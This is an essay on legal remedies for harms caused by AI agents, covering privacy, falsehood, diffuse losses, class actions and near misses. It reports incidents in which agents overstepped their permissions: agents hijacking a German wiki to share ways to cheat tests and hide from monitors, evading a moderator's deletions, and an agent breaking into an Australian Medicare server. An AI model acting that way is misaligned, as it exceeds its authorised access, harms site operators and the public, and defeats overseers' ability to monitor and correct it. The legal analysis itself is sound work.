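The law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove argue in *Privacy Harms* (2022) that American courts define harm too narrowly. They would include harms such as anxiety, lost autonomy and damaged relationships. Many privacy violations do a little harm to a lot of people or create a risk that lasts for years, so a company can escape liability because no single victim can prove much harm. They also argue that courts should not require proof of harm when the purpose of a lawsuit is to deter violations, as it often is when a legislature has given people a right to sue.

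The argument for compensating people before harm is visible seems persuasive for leaked images. The owner of a photograph may never find out who copied it, and waiting for visible harm would let the developer benefit from her ignorance.

The usual objection is that courts would fill up with trivial claims. The best evidence for it comes from Illinois, where the state's supreme court held in 2023 that the fast-food chain White Castle could be liable for each time an employee scanned a finger without valid consent. The company estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion, and few people would say its employees had suffered nearly that much harm. But the next year the legislature kept the right to sue and limited each person to one recovery, which suggests that the size of the sums was the bigger problem.

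A more serious worry is that compensation could restrict free speech. The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in 2000 that a right to control information about oneself is often a right to stop other people from speaking. If Shambaugh could recover for distress at a post that contained only true facts and opinions, so could a politician whose record an agent had summarised accurately. Courts have not settled how far the US Constitution protects an AI system's output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Even if it isn't speech, people have an interest in reading accurate criticism, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

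These concerns hardly apply to an agent that leaks a user's private files, because nobody needs those files to criticise anyone. For false statements, an order like the one in Munich is a possible compromise, since it does not restrict true statements or require a court to value distress in money. But a developer that only has to correct its agents' falsehoods after complaints has little financial reason to prevent them. Removing a false statement also does not restore a job that someone has lost because of it.

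## Does anyone have a claim when agents spread falsehood or weaken public knowledge?

Nobody has a general legal right to true information. A person who relies on an AI agent's false answer can sometimes claim for resulting harm, such as an illness or, in narrower circumstances, a financial loss, but not merely for believing something false.

Agents can cause epistemic harm in different ways. One might tell a forager that a poisonous mushroom is edible. Another might flatter a lonely user until he trusts it more than his friends and struggles to stop using it. Thousands of agents might fill a reference site with junk, leaving everyone who uses it slightly worse informed. The forager has the best chance of compensation because she has a bodily injury. The lonely user would probably need a medical diagnosis to succeed, and the site's readers have no injury that a court would recognise.

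In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to hold the Medal of Honor, as Xavier Alvarez had done. According to the leading opinion, the Constitution can protect a statement even if it is false. Laws against fraud and defamation survive because they require some further harm, such as lost money or a damaged reputation.

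### The mushroom guide

Even a serious injury caused by false information may not give someone a claim. In the Ninth Circuit case *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom enthusiasts trusted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and ate a death cap. They needed liver transplants, and their medical bills came to about $400,000. They sued Putnam, which had distributed the book in the United States but had not written or edited it, according to LexPlug's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*.

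They lost on both main arguments. The court held that the information in a book is not a product, so strict product liability did not apply. It also held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes, so the negligence claim also failed. The judges worried that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas.

A forager misled by an agent would have a better case. Putnam only sold what other people had written, whereas a developer's own model composes the answer. The court also distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. It suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to do what its designers intended. An agent that looks at a photograph and answers "edible" seems closer to a compass than to an encyclopedia, though the comparison with a book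 is stronger if the agent writes an essay about woodland fungi.

### Free speech and Section 230

Despite the early ruling in *Garcia*, a developer could also argue that the First Amendment protects its model's output, or the public's interest in reading it. This defence is strongest against a broad duty to be accurate about politics or history, and weaker against a claim that someone was poisoned after relying on an identification tool.

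Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms, probably does not protect a developer whose model writes a new answer. The statute stops courts from treating a company as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". A provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information, and the developer seems to be at least partly responsible for what its model writes. The developer could reply that the model only rearranges what other people wrote. Courts have not settled the question.

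Courts already disagree about whether Section 230 applies to algorithms that only choose which posts to show. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) describes the split. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), one federal appeals court refused to separate the algorithm from the posts it distributed, so Section 230 applied. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another treated the recommendations as TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not apply.

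The First Amendment and Section 230 defences are in tension. If an answer is the developer's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it but Section 230 does not. If it is somebody else's information, Section 230 is more likely to protect it and the First Amendment is less likely to. A developer can still argue both defences in the alternative, so a victim has to defeat both.

When an agent posts a falsehood on someone else's website, Section 230 generally protects the website because someone else supplied the post. The victim would have to sue the company or person behind the agent, if she can find out who that is.

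### The horseradish poultice

The EU's new Product Liability Directive also seems to exclude such claims, because under recital 13 information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached the same result under the old directive in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction but could not claim against the newspaper under product liability law.

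The European Law Institute, a non-profit that proposes legal reforms, thinks wrong advice from an AI system can be a defect in the software. It imagines a social media platform on which someone has posted a horseradish recipe that wrongly gives the treatment time as eight hours. If the platform's system only displays that post, the recipe is information and the platform is not liable for it. If the system writes its own recipe with the same mistake, the institute would treat the mistake as a software defect. It would do the same if the system had wrongly learned to pick out the recipes with the longest treatment times.

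On this view, someone who burns her skin after reading an AI-generated recipe can claim compensation, but someone who suffers the same burn after reading the recipe in a newspaper can't. The institute distinguishes them because in the first case the software's own function caused the injury, and a manufacturer can usually check how its software functions before releasing it.

The software must also be a product and not merely something a company uses to provide a service. The institute compares buying a car with taking a taxi, and asks four questions to determine who is really using the software:

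- Who chose this software for the task?
- Who decides when and how often it runs?
- Who gives it instructions or data?
- Who is the first to check its output?

A companion chatbot is clearly a product under this test, because the person talking to it does all four. Agents are harder to classify. A user chooses the agent and sets the task, but the agent may decide when to search, gather its own data and check its own work. The more it does alone, the more it resembles a service, like a taxi. For such cases, the institute suggests an alternative basis for liability, under which a company that provides a service with its own defective software is liable as the software's manufacturer. The institute treats all of this as tentative until the Court of Justice rules.

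Even then, the victim must have suffered a kind of damage that the Directive lists. She must also show that the software caused it, although she decided to follow the advice. National laws differ on how far such a decision breaks the chain of causation.

### Users who are manipulated or become dependent

The European Law Institute acknowledges that manipulation often causes none of the listed kinds of damage, because anxiety or low mood does not count unless it is medically recognised.

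American claimants have had some success by suing over a product's design instead of its content. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube's negligent or defective design and failure to warn of the risks were a substantial factor in harming a user. More than 1,900 lawsuits belong to the same group of cases. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a boy who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT coached him.

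These claimants allege serious injuries. Suppose instead that an agent chooses a person's news and gradually makes her more hostile to a political party, because angry users stay longer. She isn't ill, has lost no money, and may not notice the change. She almost certainly has no claim, even if the developer intended this effect.

The danger is realistic. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions alone made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Participants were paid to talk with chatbots, so the experiment does not measure how agents affect people's opinions in ordinary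 life.

AI can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans each talk with a model that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

### The takeover of DseWiki

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a German-language site about programming that anyone can edit, as a message board. The site was 25 years old and had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Researchers later counted more than 15,000 edits, in which the agents shared ways to cheat on tests and hide from human monitors.

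The researchers think OpenAI had given its agents difficult research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post. Satter and Seetharaman explain in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the agents discovered that some old wikis accept edits through unusual commands.

A moderator started deleting the pages in June, and the agents made backups. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that one agent noticed the deletions were alphabetical and directed the others to a page whose name began with ZZZ. The site was unavailable when SecurityWeek covered the story in September in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*.

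The site's operator spent hours cleaning up. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the site, said OpenAI had not contacted him. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI called the episode "an instance of misalignment" similar to others it had disclosed.

The operator has the best claim, perhaps for interference with the site. But if the clean-up took 20 hours and a court valued each hour at €50, the operator would receive €1,000, probably less than the cost of proving who ran the agents and that OpenAI was careless. A court order to stop would help little because the agents had already stopped.

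The site's readers have no claim. They don't own the wiki, nobody promised them it would stay usable, and none could show a financial loss. DseWiki had so few edits in ten years that it may not have had many readers to harm. But readers of a busy reference site that agents had made unreliable would be in much the same legal position.

Victims also need to know what happened. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and no US law required disclosure (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to regulators, and the European Commission received a report. Volunteers have since found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios,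 2026) reports that the activity on most of the new sites has not been traced to any company, so the sites' owners would not know whom to sue.

### Have AI systems polluted reference works?

Wikipedia fared better than DseWiki. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, describes an investigation by the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. OpenAI's agents had tried to edit the encyclopedia, but their edits never reached readers. The agents also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a Wikimedia service in May. The foundation found no sign that the agents had used its sites to coordinate. It mainly complained that its staff and volunteers have to find and undo whatever agents do. So the immediate harm was to the people who keep the encyclopedia accurate, and readers would suffer only if they could not keep up.

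People are publishing more text produced with AI. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) reports that detection software set to flag only 1% of articles from before ChatGPT flagged about 5% of new English articles from August 2024. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak and colleagues, 2025) looked for sudden increases in words that models favour, such as "delves", in 15 million biomedical abstracts. It estimates that researchers used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. Many of them may only have been tidying their English, so we can infer little from this figure about how many of the abstracts are false.

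Direct evidence about agents comes from Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) analysed more than 228,000 posts made over seventeen days, using a language model to help classify them. Nearly one in five was toxic, manipulative or malicious, according to BriefGlance's *AI's Shadow Network* (2026). But nobody measured whether any human believed them.

Another worry is that future models will learn from what agents write. PulseAugur's *AI agents' Reddit-like platform data reveals security risks and truthfulness drops* summarises a study in which a model became significantly less truthful after researchers trained it on Moltbook posts. Training on a similar amount of Reddit text reduced truthfulness by a comparable amount. Agents' posts may therefore be no worse as training data than ordinary online discussion, though there could soon be far more of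 them.

### A duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a new legal duty for companies that provide language models. They are mainly concerned with "careless speech", meaning answers that sound confident and helpful but contain small errors, oversimplifications or bias. They worry less about obvious blunders, because people notice those. Each subtle error may do almost no harm, but over the years many of them could degrade what a society knows.

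They searched EU law for an existing duty to be truthful and found little. Speech laws protect people's safety, reputation, privacy and equality, and a slightly wrong account of the causes of the First World War threatens none of these. Duties to be truthful mostly bind particular professions or public bodies. The most promising precedent they found is a German ruling that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. The ruling helps establish that a company is responsible for words its software generates, but it concerned harm to the claimant's reputation, which speech laws already protect.

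The proposed duty would require providers to align models with reliable sources and draw on a wider range of them. Possible measures include fact-checking and scores that show how confident a model is. According to Scimex's *Transparency needed to tackle lying AI*, its proponents also want transparency and public involvement, so that a few companies do not end up deciding what is true.

Wachter says in a University of Oxford statement (2024) that companies now have more incentive to limit their liability than to make models truthful. The *Walters* case supports this, since OpenAI's warnings about errors helped it win, even though such warnings cost almost nothing and do not make answers more accurate.

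The obvious objection to such a duty is that somebody would have to decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that removing all errors would require a comprehensive and widely accepted body of knowledge, which does not exist. A government that disliked a model's account of an election could also misuse the duty. In the United States, *Alvarez* would be a serious obstacle. A narrower duty seems more workable, because a court can check whether a cited page supports an answer without deciding whether the page is right.

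Providers might also respond by making models refuse difficult questions. That would reduce errors, but people would lose useful answers, such as those that talked Costello's participants out of conspiracy theories.

A third difficulty is working out compensation. Wachter and colleagues themselves say the harm is hard to measure, and a court can't award damages for a loss that nobody can measure or assign to a particular person, so a regulator would probably have to enforce the duty.

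It would also miss some of the harm that agents do to shared sources. The agents on DseWiki made the site harder to use, even though the tips they were exchanging may have been entirely accurate.

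## What happens when a harm is spread thinly over many people?

Suppose a company runs shopping agents for 20 million customers, and a fault makes each agent add an unwanted $4 delivery guarantee to one order. The customers lose $80 million in total. Each has a good claim for $4, but the cheapest small-claims filing in California costs $30, so hardly anyone would sue. The company keeps the $80 million unless somebody can combine the claims.

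Combining claims is harder if the harm came from many agents built by different developers, because the victims may not be able to tell which agent caused which harm. Some harms affect a whole community, so a state or city may be the only realistic claimant.

### Class actions and the clauses that block them

In a US class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. When the claim is for money, the case usually covers all of them unless they opt out. If the lawyers won the full $80 million and took a quarter, each customer would get $3. The payment would hardly matter to the customers, but the company would lose everything it gained from the fault. Judge Richard Posner wrote in 2004 that without class actions there would be no lawsuits over such sums, because "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30".

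Companies can often prevent class actions by contract. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a class waiver makes each customer bring any claim alone. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. California's courts refused to enforce most class waivers covering small consumer claims, but the US Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal arbitration law overrode this rule. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, the Court enforced a waiver against a restaurant that could have won at most $38,549 and would have needed expert evidence costing several hundred thousand dollars. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms for the United States contain both clauses.

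Lawyers have responded by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once, since the company usually must pay most of the fees. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, at a cost of about $9.5 million in filing fees alone. But the lawyers have to sign up every claimant, which is not worth doing for $4 each. Companies have also adapted. OpenAI's terms, for example, group similar claims into batches of up to 50.

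A waiver normally binds only people who agreed to it. If the shopping agents had instead been selling to strangers on other websites, those strangers might never have accepted the company's terms.

Claimants also need common proof, meaning evidence that settles the main questions for the whole class at once. This is easy if every agent added the same $4, but harder if the agents haggled, overcharging some customers by $1 and others by $9, and lied to only some of them. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together for discrimination, largely because thousands of local managers had decided pay and promotions.

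The company would say that its agents also made millions of separate decisions. The customers could reply, fairly persuasively, that agents running on one model with the same instructions are more like a single manager than thousands of managers. The agents' logs might also show how much each customer overpaid. In federal court, every class member would still need standing to recover damages.

Even a successful class action often pays few of the victims. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission studied settlements that required people to file a claim. In the median settlement, 9% of those who received a notice filed.

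### Representative actions in Europe

European countries rely less on private lawyers. The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which member states had to apply from June 2023, lets approved bodies such as consumer organisations sue for compensation on consumers' behalf. It covers breaches of listed EU laws, including those on unfair commercial practices, data protection and AI. Arbitration clauses are a smaller obstacle than in the United States, because EU law treats many of them as unfair to consumers.

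Member states can choose whether consumers have to sign up for a lawsuit. Germany requires them to, and they can do so until three weeks after the final hearing. If 5% of the 20 million customers signed up, the company would pay $4 million and keep $76 million. Germany also limits an outside funder to 10% of the proceeds, which here would be $400,000, possibly less than the lawsuit costs. The Netherlands includes its own residents unless they opt out, so a Dutch case could recover much more of the loss.

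Under English law, the outcome depends on the type of claim. In *Lloyd v. Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim on behalf of about 4 million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked, because nobody had shown what each of them had suffered. Competition law allows opt-out claims, but they may recover little. A claim against Mastercard on behalf of about 46 million people began at £14 billion and settled in 2025 for £200 million, about 1.4% of the original amount.

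### Rents and petrol prices

The RealPage lawsuits show what class actions can achieve against software that costs many people a little. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords. Renters allege that landlords conspired to use the program to raise rents and restrict the supply of flats, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms involved.

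On 15 October 2026 a federal court approved 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359,925,000 in total. People who rented an affected flat between October 2018 and November 2025 can claim until 29 January 2027, and the case continues against other defendants (*RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, by Robins Kaplan, the renters' co-lead lawyers). Greystar, the largest US landlord, agreed to pay $50 million to the class and $7 million to nine states (Fortune, 2025). RealPage agreed with the US Justice Department to stop using rivals' confidential data when it calculates rents (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026).

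The settlements probably cover only a small part of the loss. In 2024 the White House's economic advisers estimated that such software had cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023, so the settlements come to about 9% of a single year's estimated harm. But the estimate depends on an economic model, and other defendants may still have to pay.

The settlements also leave the legal question open, since the defendants deny wrongdoing and the court did not rule on the allegations, as FOX 26 Houston's *Texas renters* (2026) reports. This matters for agents because US competition law prohibits agreements to fix prices, but does not prohibit rivals from independently charging high prices while watching one another. The renters could point to shared software and data as evidence of an agreement, but even that may not be enough. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Las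 Vegas hotels had restrained competition simply by licensing the same company's pricing software.

Pricing agents could raise prices without any agreement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that AI systems can learn to collude because it is profitable, even if no developer intended it. Its main example is German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing software in 2017. The economist Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised profit margins by 9% at stations with competitors, and by 28% where two stations competed and both adopted the software. Margins did not rise where only one of the two adopted it, which suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

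If drivers paid an extra cent or two per litre as a result, together they lost a lot of money, but they would struggle to find anyone who had broken the law. California and New York have passed laws against some rent-setting software, and a legislature could similarly ban certain kinds of pricing agent without requiring proof of an agreement.

### The flash crash

It can be even harder to find a wrongdoer when the agents have different owners and aims. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, though it soon recovered most of this. Regulators reported that an investment company had used an automated program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program kept its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume,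 so the first program sold faster.

Exchanges later cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before the crash, so an investor whose automatic order had sold his shares at half price got nothing back. He could hardly sue the investment company for selling legally, or the trading firms for reselling what they had bought. Prosecutors eventually convicted a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel, but economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

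AI agents could interact in similar ways in many more markets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that a fault could spread further if a few models control very many agents, since the agents might all react to the same signal at once. It also argues that agents can do what their users want and still cause a disaster together. A developer that aligns its own agent well therefore may not prevent this kind of harm, and a court that examined each agent separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

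Tort law has tools for harm with several causes. *Acting with AI* (2026) lists joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers, and contribution, which lets that wrongdoer recover part of it from the others. But each defendant must have committed a wrong. These tools would help if three developers carelessly released agents that together overloaded a website, but not if each agent had sent a reasonable number of requests.

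Sometimes nobody can reconstruct what influenced an agent. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers an agent that picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of others on a platform such as Moltbook, the social network for agents, so that its conduct may not be traceable to any one person's choices. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) offers a more hopeful comparison with companies, which the law already treats as single legal entities instead of working out what each employee contributed. The comparison is useful where one business runs a team of agents, but weaker where strangers' agents happen to meet, since those agents have no common owner or bank account. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also left open how contracts that allocate risk among several agents' operators would interact with negligence and vicarious liability.

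### Market-share liability

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) offers a possible solution where every defendant was at fault but the victim can't tell which one harmed her. Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she did not know which one had made her mother's pills. California's supreme court held that if she sued companies with a substantial share of the market, each would have to pay in proportion to its share, unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

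Dividing liability among developers could help the owners of websites that unidentified agents have damaged. Suppose agents from three developers have been ignoring a reference site's access limits, and the repairs cost $550,000. The site kept poor records, so its owner can't show whose agents caused the damage. Each developer could pay a share of the repair bill equal to its share of all agent traffic.

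The difficulty is that DES was made to the same formula by every company, whereas agents differ. Suppose developer A has invested heavily in alignment, and its agents ignore a site's limits in one visit out of 10,000. For developers B and C the figure is one in 1,000. A court could divide the bill by traffic alone, or multiply each company's traffic by how often its agents misbehave:

| Developer | Share of traffic | Visits that break the limits | Payment by traffic | Payment by traffic and misbehaviour |
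|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | $275,000 | $50,000 |
| B | 30% | 1 in 1,000 | $165,000 | $300,000 |
| C | 20% | 1 in 1,000 | $110,000 | $200,000 |

If the court used traffic alone, A would pay the most even though its agents probably did the least damage, and it would gain little from its investment in alignment. The last column gives a much better incentive, but someone trustworthy would have to measure how often each company's agents misbehave.

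Another advantage of applying *Sindell* to agents is that a company can avoid paying by proving that it wasn't responsible, which would give developers a reason to keep complete logs and make their agents identify themselves. Many courts outside California have been reluctant to follow the case, though, particularly for products that are not interchangeable. It also would not help the investor in the flash crash, because it helps plaintiffs who can't tell which of several wrongdoers harmed them, and he had difficulty finding even one.

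### When the victim is a society

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. If a biased facial recognition system leads the police to stop an innocent Black man, he suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to everyone the system misidentifies. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone shares, such as living in a society that treats its citizens equally, so it affects even people the system never scans.

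The $4 overcharge is a collective harm under this classification, and a class action is a natural remedy because the total is the sum of 20 million small losses. Adding up claims works less well for damage to elections, the rule of law or shared knowledge. Smuha argues that individuals seldom challenge such damage because they may not know about it, their own part of it may be too small to justify the cost, or they may have consented to the practice in return for something they wanted. Drawing on environmental law, she proposes mandatory impact assessments, public monitoring, and rights to go to court without proving individual harm.

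*First, Do No Harm* (Pfeiffer, 2023) similarly proposes letting third parties bring class actions on behalf of society at large. Judges would still have to decide how much compensation to award for weakening a democracy and who should receive it.

US states can already bring some of these claims on behalf of their residents under various statutes, and an arbitration clause that a customer accepted generally does not bind the state. So a state attorney general could sue the company that took $4 from each customer even if every customer had signed a class waiver.

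States and cities can also sue over a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. Traditional examples are blocking a road and polluting a river. A court can order the defendant to pay for reducing the problem, which is called abatement.

New Mexico used this law against Meta. In August 2026 a judge found that the design of Facebook and Instagram had contributed to a mental health crisis among young people, and ordered Meta to pay $567 million. Of this, $420 million is for treatment and $90 million for screening, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). A jury had already imposed a $375 million civil penalty. Meta plans to appeal.

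Later that month Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) gives figures of up to $18 billion and 48 states. The young woman who won the Los Angeles case against Meta and YouTube was awarded $6 million. The state settlement is large enough to affect a company's decisions, although it is only about a month of Meta's revenue. But money for public programmes does not compensate particular victims, so a teenager who has already paid for therapy may receive nothing.

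The opioid cases have been less consistent. Huntington and Cabell County in West Virginia sued the three largest US drug distributors in 2017 for flooding the area with painkillers. On 19 November 2026 Judge David Faber ruled for the distributors, as he had before (Dickerson 2026, *Faber again rules for distributors in Huntington, Cabell opioid case*). He wrote that the communities' theory was essentially that the volume of opioids was "in and of itself unreasonable" (Beck 2026, *Cabell lawyers didn’t prove opioid flood was a ‘public nuisance,’ judge rules*). Pennsylvania's supreme court will decide whether Philadelphia can sue pharmacies on a similar basis (O’Brien 2026, *Pa. SC will decide fate of Philadelphia’s ‘public nuisance’ opioid lawsuit*). Yet opioid companies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion in settlements, so an uncertain claim can still be expensive for defendants.

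A city suing over AI agents would probably need evidence like New Mexico's about what the company knew and chose, not just evidence that its agents were widespread. The city would have an advantage over cities that sue manufacturers, because a company that runs agents on its own servers can change or stop them at any time. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021 partly because a manufacturer does not control its product after selling it. The city would still have to identify a public right, and no court has clearly recognised one to usable websites or accurate reference works.

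### Losses from lawful competition

The law does not treat some very large losses as wrongs. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival who had opened a school nearby and forced them to cut their fees from 40 pence a quarter to 12. The court held that they had no claim, and the law has not fundamentally changed since. A translator who loses her clients to a cheaper AI agent can't sue its developer, however severe or predictable her loss.

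The usual justification is that other people gain. Suppose the translator earned $60,000 a year, and an agent now does the same work for $5,000, which just covers its running costs. Her clients save $55,000. If she finds another job at $35,000, she loses $25,000, and society gains $30,000 overall. But if she can't find other work, she loses the full $60,000, which is $5,000 more than her clients save. So the argument depends on how easily people find new jobs, and it doesn't show that the translator should bear the cost of everyone else's gain.

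Whether this is a compensation gap depends on what counts as harm. If any serious loss counts, unemployment caused by AI could be the largest gap. Smuha defines harm more narrowly, as a *wrongful* setback to someone's interests, which would exclude ordinary competition. Her definition seems more useful for thinking about alignment. An agent that translates perfectly, deceives nobody and does exactly what its user wants will take more work from translators than a worse agent would. Making its developer pay for translators' lost income would discourage useful agents without making any agent better behaved. Unemployment insurance, retraining or taxes could help translators without discouraging useful agents.

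But a lawful practice can still do harm worth preventing. The trade adviser Heidi Lund argues in *Collective Societal Risks* that EU rules overlook the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. For example, pricing agents that learn not to undercut each other may break no law. Yet unlike the translator's clients, who get a cheaper service, their customers pay more and get nothing better in return. Some people who would have bought at the competitive price go without.

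## Who can claim when no victim can be identified?

Drivers who pay an extra cent per litre because of pricing agents have lost money, but some harms have no identifiable victim. An agent might break into a power company's controls and leave without changing anything. It might leak identity numbers, so that fraud rises but nobody can tell which frauds came from the leak. It might ruin a public archive that nobody owns, or help cause a disaster that no court or company survives. Usually nobody can claim damages for harms like these unless a legislature has chosen someone to claim on the public's behalf.

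### Risks that did no harm

Negligence law requires actual damage, so a drunk driver who hits nobody owes nothing to the pedestrians she could have killed, though she may have committed a crime. The requirement exists mainly because damages are supposed to return victims to their earlier position, and an unharmed pedestrian is already in that position. Courts also worry that there would be too many claims, and that paying healthy people would use up money that injured people will need later.

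The same rule applies to AI. In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a class action by people who said Google had activated its Gemini model in three services without their consent. They had not shown any injury, according to Mealey's *AI Privacy Suit Against Google Dismissed For Lack Of Alleged Specific Harm* (2026).

In theory, the rule need not make companies careless. Suppose each test of an agent that isn't properly isolated from the internet has a 1% chance of causing $100 million in damage. A court could charge the developer $1 million for every such test, or $100 million only when a test causes the damage. Either way, the developer pays $1 million per test on average, so it has the same reason to isolate the agent.

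This does not hold if the developer would not pay in full for the damage, either because the law does not compensate that kind of harm or because the damages would exceed the company's assets. Near misses therefore matter most for the largest harms and for harms the law does not compensate.

Courts have made a few exceptions to the damage requirement. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), the tyre company had dumped toxic waste at a landfill, and chemicals had reached the neighbours' wells. None of the neighbours who sued had cancer, but California's supreme court held that people in their position could recover the cost of medical checks if they reasonably needed them. But in *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court refused to give a healthy railway worker who had breathed in asbestos a lump sum for check-ups, noting that tens of millions of people might have similar claims. State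 courts disagree on which approach is right.

A hospital could make a similar argument about its computers. If an agent gained control of the hospital's servers, it might have left a hidden way back in, and the hospital might need to pay a security firm to watch for intruders for a year. But *Potter* was about human health, and a court would have to extend it a long way to cover servers.

### The Medicare portal

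Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried to get non-public data from one government institute and failed, then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

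OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, at an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force (AAP, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

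Any claim for damages would be small. Suppose ten specialists spent 20 working days on the investigation, at A$1,000 a day each. That comes to A$200,000. Now suppose that an agent behaving like this had a 1% chance of reaching the records of 10 million patients, and that each exposure would have done A$200 of harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × 10 million × A$200 = A$20 million, or 100 times the claim. (All of these figures are invented, and the 1% is especially hard to estimate.)

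The government has instead responded by planning a dedicated AI safety regulator, according to AAP's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026), and it wants to pass AI safety legislation in 2027. The inquiry also had to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Criminal law suits near misses better than compensation law does, because many offences, such as drunk driving, do not require damage. But hacking offences usually require proof of somebody's state of mind, so a prosecutor would have much the same difficulty as a private claimant.

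A regulator also has to find out about near misses, and existing law does little to ensure this. California's SB 53 requires leading AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. To qualify, an incident generally has to cause death or injury, or materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. LawAI's *How Should AI Companies Approach Internal Use Reporting Under SB 53?* concludes that even the Hugging Face breach probably did not qualify. The Medicare breach did less damage, so a similar incident in California would probably not qualify either.

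### Who pays for the emergency response?

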